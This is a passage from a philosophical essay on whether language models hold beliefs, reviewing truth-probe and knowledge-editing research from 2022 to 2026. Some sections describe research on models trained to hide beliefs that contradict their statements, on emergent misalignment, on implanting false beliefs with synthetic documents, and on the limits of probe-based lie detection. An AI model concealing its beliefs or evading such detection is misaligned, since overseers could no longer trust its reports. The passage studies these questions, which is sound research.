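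Desires are even harder to explain as positions in activation space. The woman expects rain, a farmer wants it, and a child may merely imagine it, but what they have in mind belongs in the same place on a map of the weather. A map can show where the rain is, but not that someone wants it to be somewhere else. Churchland would have to say that the same pattern has different effects in different parts of the brain, or that a further axis separates expecting from wanting. Either could be true, but in both cases the state would have a content and also work as an expectation or a wish, which is what philosophers mean by a propositional attitude.

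The contents also have to match exactly for the explanation to work. The woman takes her umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that she will stay dry only if she takes it. If she wanted to stay *warm*, a similar desire, the same belief would give her no reason to take it. Fodor and Lepore make this point with imitation diamonds, which manufacturers make as similar to real diamonds as they can, but which buyers value very differently. They expected Churchland to reply that a new theory need not do the old theory's jobs, and they compared this to buying a pig in a poke. The complaint is fair, because we use beliefs and desires mainly to explain why people act, and any replacement has to explain that too.

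State-space semantics remains a good theory of a narrower subject, concepts. It explains how a network can recognise a new mine, why some cases seem more typical than others, and why people confuse similar colours. Churchland thought these were among the subjects that folk psychology explained least well. A defender of beliefs can accept the theory as an account of what beliefs are made from.

### Does shared geometry group the networks that agree?

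Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that networks storing the same information have nothing in common that a science of weights and units could describe. Churchland's account of learning seemed to make this problem worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified a person's theory of the world with a single point in the space of all possible weights. Networks A and B would therefore have had different theories even about the sentences on which they agreed.

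The geometry of activations provides the missing description. A researcher could give both networks the same 17 sentences about animals, calculate the 136 distances between pairs of hidden activation patterns in each network, and correlate the two lists. The procedure doesn't refer to any particular weight or unit. If the correlation were high between all networks that learned these facts, and low between them and networks that learned other facts, the first group would form a class that science could describe.

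But it would be the wrong class for folk psychology, which groups people by individual beliefs. Two people can share nearly all their concepts and disagree about whether fish have eggs. If only the pattern for "Fish have eggs" differs between the two networks, just 16 of the 136 distances change, and the overall correlation might barely change. The measure can therefore show that two networks classify things similarly without showing that they represent any particular fact the same way.

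Network A's output unit adds up the four hidden values, each multiplied by a weight, and gives "true" if the total is high enough. This draws a flat boundary through the four-dimensional space of hidden values, with the accepted sentences on one side. Every network that accepts "Dogs have fur" has its pattern for that sentence on the accepting side of its own boundary, however different its weights are. This shared property picks out networks by what they accept, one sentence at a time. It belongs to a network's response to a sentence it has just been given, so it is closer to an occurrent belief than to a stored one. Researchers have since looked for such a boundary inside language models, where it is called a truth direction. The idea is awkward for eliminativists, because the only way to say what these networks have in common is to name the proposition that they all accept.

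## 2022 to 2026: looking for belief with truth probes

Network A has a flat boundary between the sentences it accepts and those it rejects because Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained it to classify sentences. Nobody trains the middle layers of a language model to do that, so it would be more surprising if true and false statements separated along a line there too. Researchers have been looking for such a *truth direction* since 2022, partly because they hope to detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false.

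### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers run a language model on many statements that they have labelled true or false. For each one they record the activation vector **h** at some layer, usually at the last token, because by then attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. They then fit a vector **w** that predicts the labels. Most studies use a linear probe:

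p = σ(**w**·**h**), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **w** is the proposed truth direction, and **w**·**h** is the sum obtained by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function σ turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1, which is above one half if the sum is positive.

Suppose that a layer had only two units, with these activations:

"Paris is in France": **h** = (1, 2)

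"Paris is in Poland": **h** = (−1, −2)

With **w** = (1, 2), the totals are 5 and −5, so the probe gives the true sentence 0.99 and the false one 0.01.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe might score well by working out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check for this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Probes trained on statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized model and 1.0 on the real one, so the information must come from what the model learned in training.

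### Probes that failed on the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. They gave a model pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, and looked for a direction that gave each pair opposite scores. Their method minimises this quantity over many pairs, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the scores of the two statements:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

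Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a value of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Researchers can use the method without knowing which statement in a pair is true, so it might reveal a model's view on questions that people cannot answer. But swapping the two scores leaves the value unchanged, so the method does not show which end of the direction stands for truth. The value would also be low for a direction that tracks any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as being what most people believe.

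Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements, and in 2023 reported high accuracy. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements had included "Penguins can fly", for example, but not "Penguins cannot fly". Their probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once negated sentences were added, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences, according to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024).

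The two-unit example shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose that the second unit responds to how closely Paris is associated with the country in the sentence, whether or not the sentence contains "not":

"Paris is not in Poland": **h** = (1, −2)

"Paris is not in France": **h** = (−1, 2)

The same probe gives the true sentence 0.05 and the false one 0.95. It had relied mostly on association, which matched truth perfectly in its training data. A probe trained on all four sentences would give the second unit no weight. With **w** = (2, 0), it gives both true sentences 0.88 and both false ones 0.12.

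Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), found much the same arrangement in real models. True and false statements separated within a plane, along one direction whether or not they contained "not", and along another in which the difference reversed for negated statements. They report that a classifier built on this finding distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

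Bao and colleagues attributed the failure on negation to the language models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the most capable model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The threshold for success was low (any score above 0.5), but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

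### Changing a model's verdict

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) therefore tested whether changing the model's activations changed its answers.

Marks and Tegmark first had to find the right activations. They asked Llama 2 models to label statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the original one at a time. Apart from those at the city's name and at the model's final answer, the replacements that most affected the output were at the end of the statement and at its full stop. They hypothesized that these activations record whether the whole statement is true.

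They estimated a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Then they added this vector to the activations for other false statements, and subtracted it for true ones. To measure the effect on false statements, let *D* be the probability of answering "true" minus the probability of answering "false":

effect = (*D* for shifted false statements − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

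Suppose *D* is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raises the value for false statements to 0.56. The effect is then 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. A value of 1 would mean that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones.

In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction learned from affirmative and negated statements about cities carried over to an unrelated subject, the meanings of Spanish words, where its effects were 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. Logistic regression, another common way of fitting a probe, was trained on the same city statements. Its direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds.

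Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes were only detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-weight model assigns France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements in general, the false ones tended to be more probable. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of these statements, so the truth probes must have been detecting something other than probability. The interventions gave less clear evidence. Shifting activations along the direction for probable text still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-weight model, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones.

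### From single facts to sums

Most of these studies chose one layer and used simple statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family. They used nine tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | Example | Where probes start to work well |
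|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers |
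| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | Late layers |
| Sums with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |

Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10 they scored about 0 on negated facts, so they ranked the false ones above the true ones almost every time, as the toy probe did. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same facts handled negation well.

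The cause was the pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the other. The plane spanned by the two directions therefore seems to reflect a stage of processing in which the model links Paris with France before it applies the "not".

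Probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts and on counts of two cities, which a model can check without really counting, but they did much worse on longer lists. Even probes trained and tested on longer lists scored lower than probes trained and tested on two cities. Their scores fell with the third city and changed little with the fourth and fifth. Probes trained on single sums also got worse with each added operation, and those trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on sums with three operations.

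Small models may be unable to work out such sums while reading them, in which case a probe would have no judgment to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers, and their harder statements were also longer. But inability cannot explain all of the failures, because some information about the truth of five-city lists was present, in a different direction from the one found with two-city lists. Probes trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on such lists, while probes trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on them.

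Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions by giving the model either a statement alone or a statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For the simplest factual tasks, the truth directions in these two conditions were almost at right angles. Rewording the question changed the direction little, but when "Answer:" was left out, the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. The instructions also made probes trained on sums with two operations much better at classifying simple facts, raising their average score to 0.96. It looks as if a model represents truth differently when it is about to judge a statement than when it is only reading one.

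### Flattery, pretence and role-play

A model could also represent truth differently for different subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of these kinds generalised well to the others but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

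One was flattery, which Ying and colleagues tested by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a student who defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may sincerely have changed her mind, so a probe that does not flag a switch has not necessarily missed a lie.

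In the other test, the model had instructions to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the wrong thing to say. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the instructions would have scored near 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though probes trained on one kind often miss it. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one kind and others that worked for several, and concluded that truth directions range from general to specific. Chat training seems to change how these directions are arranged. In the 70-billion-weight model, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on flattery before chat training and 0.62 after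 it.

The general direction was of little use in answering questions. Ying and colleagues shifted activations in an 8-billion-weight Llama model while it compared a correct answer with a wrong one. Most of the specific directions helped, raising the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. They suggest that the general direction may be only a mixture of specific directions, and that the model uses the specific ones. These effects are much smaller than Marks and Tegmark's, but the tasks differ. Answering a question requires the model to find the answer, not just to report whether a given statement is true.

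Role-play can test whether probes detect anything beyond what a model is about to say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light. They scaled a truth probe's scores so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. They also challenged the model's claims, adapting tests designed for facts implanted by training.

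After training on 300 answers in character, the model almost always claimed to be the character, but its scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When challenged, it defended those beliefs 14 per cent of the time. After a more intensive kind of character training, the scores rose by 0.12 and the model defended the beliefs 62 per cent of the time. Scores rose most with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Scores for falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time.

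So the probes can distinguish playing a part from something closer to accepting it. This helps with a difficulty Chalmers raised: knowing which proposition a system represents does not show whether the system believes it. But probe scores match behaviour only roughly. Intensive character training produced more stubborn claims than emergent misalignment did, yet changed the scores less than half as much.

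Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a harder test from 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Two kinds of activation probe had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but both were much less accurate on these 13. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

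Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that what the probe reads is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. This matters because, if a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain its success. The evidence is very good for simple facts, where several studies found nearly perfect probes. Failures on long sums in small models count for little, because the standard does not require a model to have beliefs about everything.

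*Coherence* means that the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high score, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording a sentence should not change its score. The readings should also extend to combinations of sentences. Probes now do fairly well on negation in the middle layers of capable models. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did noticeably better with "and". These tests check only whether true statements score higher than false ones, not whether the scores obey the laws of probability, as degrees of belief should. For example, "A and B" should never score higher than "A".

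*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading a model's representation of truth works across topics. The evidence is mixed. Researchers have found a general truth direction, but truth directions also vary with the topic, the layer, the difficulty of the task and the instructions. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly for practical reasons, since researchers have little use for a representation they must find again for every topic. Failing to meet it is therefore the weakest ground for denying that a model has beliefs. A person's brain might register the truth of a sum and of a rumour in different ways, and nobody would conclude from this that the person believed neither.

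*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output, the way believers rely on beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Suppose researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

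Marks and Tegmark's interventions are good evidence that models use the representations found by probes to label statements, but choosing an umbrella requires combining a belief with a goal. The small and partly negative effects in Ying and colleagues' experiment show that success at labelling does not guarantee success at other tasks. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found no significant relation between divergences in the beliefs decoded by probes and divergences in the models' choices. It concluded that probes alone could not show whether the beliefs affected the predictions.

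Probing could also be combined with the behavioural method of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which infers a degree of belief from a model's answers. Researchers could change the probed representation and check whether the model's judgments, decisions and bets all shift as they would if its degree of belief had changed. Such a shift would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than a change in a single label.

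### What the direction represents

Fodor and Lepore asked Churchland what the axes of his activation spaces stood for, and we can ask the same about a truth direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its *content*, what it represents. Probing can identify a vehicle without showing what it represents.

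Negated sentences give good reason to think that probes detect more than plausibility. It is harder to rule out that they detect popular opinion. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Bao and colleagues suspect that probes pick up a mixture of fact and widely held belief, because models learn from what people write.

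To help vindicate belief, a probe must track what the model takes to be true, including its mistakes. Probes trained on facts that everyone knows give little evidence that they do this, because on those facts truth, popular opinion and the model's own view nearly always agree. Common misconceptions, such as that the colour red enrages bulls, could help to separate them. If a model consistently answers that bulls react to the movement of the cape, but a probe gives the misconception a high score, the probe is probably tracking popular opinion. If the model's answers and plans instead reflect the misconception, the high score is what one would expect from a probe that tracks belief.

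### Judgments and stored beliefs

Even a perfect truth probe would detect only part of what folk psychology means by belief. The signal appears at the end of a statement the model has just been given, and its direction depends on whether the model is about to answer a question, so it is much more like an occurrent judgment than a dispositional belief. A model processing a recipe presumably has no activation marking "Paris is in France" as true, although it would answer correctly if asked. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's reply that activation patterns do not last therefore applies to truth directions too.

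For judgments about simple statements, truth probes give substantial support to semantic interpretability, one part of propositional modularity. Researchers can tell which proposition the model is processing and often whether it represents that proposition as true. Truth probes also give some support to causal activity, since changing the signal they detect can reverse the model's true-or-false judgment.

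Truth probes don't test whether stored beliefs are functionally discrete. One truth direction can serve thousands of statements, so finding it doesn't show how the weights store the information behind each judgment. A probe might show that a model judges both "the hotel is closed" and "the morning train no longer runs" to be true, but not which of these it relied on to conclude that the butler is lying. A probe also can't show whether a model could lose the information about where Henry's keys are and keep everything else. To find that out, researchers have to change the weights and see which other answers change.

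## 2022 to 2026: editing single facts as a test of separate beliefs

*Knowledge editing* means changing a trained model so that it treats a chosen statement as true. It can test functional discreteness directly, because a belief that is separate in this sense can change while unrelated beliefs stay the same. The model should also revise whatever follows from the new belief, just as a person who learns that a friend has moved from Leeds to Toronto normally stops suggesting lunch in Leeds.

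### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. They began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called *causal tracing*. It involves running the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

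- In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
- In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the third, they keep the noise but put back one activation vector from the first run.

effect of the vector = probability of "Seattle" in the third run − probability in the second

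In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Putting back a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feedforward layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention layers did.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated a feedforward layer as a store of keys and values. The key **k** is an activation vector that stands for the subject. The layer's weight matrix **W** turns it into a value **v**, which carries what the layer has stored about that subject, so **Wk** = **v**. To change a fact, they searched for a new value **v**′ that would make the model give the new answer, and then changed the weights so that the same key produced it. In simplified form:

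**W**′ = **W** + **uk**ᵀ, where **u** = (**v**′ − **Wk**)/(**k**·**k**)

The added matrix has "rank one", meaning that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It can alter every weight in **W**, but it changes the output for another key only to the extent that the key overlaps with **k**. The same rule gives the change that removed the gardener's fact from the small butler network. The key was (1, 1, −1, −1), the output was −1 and the new output had to be 0, so **u** is ¼ and the change is (1, 1, −1, −1)/4. Keys in a real model overlap, and ROME's full formula corrects for this using overlaps measured on Wikipedia text. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the change can reveal which layer someone has edited.

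Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96 per cent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement reduced that figure to 40 per cent. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and had invented the first vaccine, but it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, much as before.

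This is much better evidence against Ramsey, Stich and Garon than a network with four weights. The layer stores information in a distributed way and the edit alters the whole matrix, yet most answers about other people stay the same. But ROME's changes are narrower than changes of belief. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits, and nobody who understood both sentences would accept only one of them.

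### Editing a fact where it is not stored

If ROME worked by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing also helped little in choosing where to erase or strengthen a fact.

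Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked well at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override what the others contribute.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Tracing identified the same region as in ordinary language models, though recall was more spread out. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with that region.

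A belief can be separate without having its own location, as in Henry's case. But the mismatch makes a successful edit weaker evidence that a belief has changed, because an edit that works in a layer that did not store the old fact may have left that fact unchanged.

### Prince's new sibling

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what happens to related facts when a single fact is edited. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits, each with questions about its consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

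| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | ROME on GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince. | 26.5% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. | 37.9% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe. | 37.7% |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. | Over 86% |
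| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. | Varies greatly |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before. | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average scores for three editing methods on several models ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. In a sample of 200 failures by ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model gave its old answer only about a fifth of the time. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or a non-answer such as "unknown".

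The researchers also tried leaving the weights unchanged and beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. The model could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so much of the failure comes from the editing method. But "Imagine that" introduces a supposition, so this success does not show that the model came to believe the new fact.

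Later methods have not solved the problem. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *ChainEdit* that four editing methods scored only 19 to 24 per cent on logical generalisation with Llama 3 8B. After an edit that changed the president of the United States, for example, a model might still name the previous president's wife as first lady. They raised one method's score from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent by using logical rules to work out the implied facts and editing those too. That makes a model more useful, but it is more like correcting every affected record than changing one belief and letting the consequences follow.

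Dong and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. The expected answer to a question may depend on a university being in one city when the model has stored another. The model then gets the answer wrong even if it has reasoned correctly from the edit, so some of the reported failures come from differences in background facts.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, measuring both how far edits spread and how much damage they did. On average, about 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did, but so did about 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. An edit that moves a footballer to another team, for instance, should not change his nationality.

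The way ROME works may explain how such heavy damage can occur despite its good results on similar subjects. Its key stands for Pierre Curie, not for his field of work, so a new value for that key can disturb anything else the layer has stored about him without affecting facts about Millikan. AlphaEdit, a later method, allows only changes that have no effect on a set of protected keys. It still disturbed 71 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, the highest figure of the five, presumably because protecting the keys for other subjects does not protect facts that share the edited key.

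Overlap can also help an edit spread. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tested whether an edit reaches a related fact more reliably when training on either fact would push the weights in similar directions. Huang and colleagues found this association for most methods. They also found that facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key were more likely to be damaged. The butler network had the same trade-off between spread and damage.

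### Facts that survive an edit

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the original fact after an edit. They edited thousands of facts with ROME and with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. One edit made a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". They then trained a single mask, which sets selected positions in the edited weight matrix to zero, so that models went back to preferring the original answers.

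The mask also worked on 1,700 edits that were not used to train it. In three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, it restored the preference for the original answer in 68 to 82 per cent of these cases, usually by removing no more than about a tenth of the edited layer's weights. The mask is only a list of weights to delete and could hardly contain the 1,700 original answers, so most of the original facts must still have been in the models.

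Holmov and colleagues traced how the edits had hidden the original facts. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times its usual size. Later attention layers responded strongly to it, while later feedforward layers processed the original fact much as before. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so most edits seem to depend on this mechanism.

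This explains why the consequences of an edit so often fail to follow. If "radium" is still in the model and a stronger signal is overriding it, a question that reaches the fact by another route may get an answer based on radium, or a confused mixture of the old and new answers. It also means that ROME rarely makes a model lose a belief, as Henry did.

### Implanting beliefs with documents

A different approach is to train a model on text from an imagined world in which the new claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with two others by measuring what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts. *Generality* means that the model uses the claim in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant. *Robustness* means that the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument. *Internal similarity* means that the model's activations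 for the claim resemble its activations for things it already treated as true.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted reports of earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group contained egregious errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

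For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of implanting it:

- Prompting used the most convincing of 20 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation.
- AlphaEdit changed the weights directly, after the researchers had broken the description into single-sentence facts.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

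To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the implanted claim without mentioning it. A model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and prompted models both usually relied on the false temperature. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and repeating the edits in more wordings did not help. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because its designers built it to replace one short answer with another, not to implant a whole story.

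To test robustness, the researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some egregious claims. Some of the models trained on documents even tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference.

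Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the claims. They told a model without this training to pretend that each claim was true. It scored well on direct questions, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The trained models behaved differently, so pretence is a poor explanation of their behaviour.

The researchers measured internal similarity with truth probes. After either document training or prompting, the probes mostly scored the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the egregious claims. A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. The researchers trained probes specifically to pick out the implanted falsehoods and tested them on subjects absent from the probes' training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all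 those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

The claims that the probes missed were also the easiest to accept, because the original model had little or no evidence against the later events and often favoured the false version before any training. The probes' successes are not clear evidence of disbelief either, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect traces of that.

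Variety in the documents mattered most for generality. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. The size of the change to the weights mattered less. Slocum and colleagues usually trained rank-64 adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices. Rank-one adapters worked badly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. ROME's results are therefore probably shallow because it computes its change to produce one answer, not simply because the change is rank-one. Training on varied documents instead favours changes that help with many different uses of the claim.

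Document training had side effects too. Models sometimes brought up the implanted claim when answering distantly related questions. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting every invented document with a special tag.

### What a rational believer would change

To score an edit, researchers need to know what should follow from it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that this is often unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear what it should conclude about the rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back. Edits also come without a source. A person who heard only "The Space Needle is in London" would want to know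 who said so, and might reasonably refuse to believe it.

To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world of 100,000 facts in which some facts make others likely. A person's place of education, for example, affects their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on text about this world, and calculated how an ideal reasoner using the laws of probability would respond to each edit:

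P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(school) × P(occupation given school)

Suppose 80 per cent of people from one university are politicians, compared with 10 per cent from another. If an edit sets the probability that a woman attended the first at 95 per cent and the second at 5 per cent, the probability that she is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77.

Every edit succeeded, and answers about other people hardly changed. But when the new fact should have changed the most probable answer to a related question, the model answered correctly only 1 per cent of the time. It gave the new university but still gave the old occupation. However, the model was tiny, and its probabilities for a statement and its negation were inconsistent even before editing, so the edits were not the only cause of the errors.

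Hase and colleagues give three possible reasons why an edit fails to spread. The editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating the many people who wrote its training text. In the last case, it is unclear whose belief the edit was supposed to change. They add that models learn from a fixed body of text and so get little practice in revising beliefs, which means a few extra steps of training may not trigger anything like revision.

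Folk psychology holds people to a lower standard than ideal reasoning. It expects a new belief to affect what a person says and does, but it allows people to miss consequences. Someone in Leeds may know that a friend has moved to Toronto and still phone at nine in the morning, when it is four in the morning in Toronto. Hase and colleagues note that it would be irrational to stop everything else to trace every implication of each new fact. A fair test therefore covers consequences that a person would draw if someone raised them, and can be passed without getting every one right. By that standard, document training often passes. ROME mostly fails, because its edits miss consequences that people draw easily, such as who Carminowe's sibling is once they learn that Carminowe is Prince's sibling.

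### Which failures count against separate beliefs

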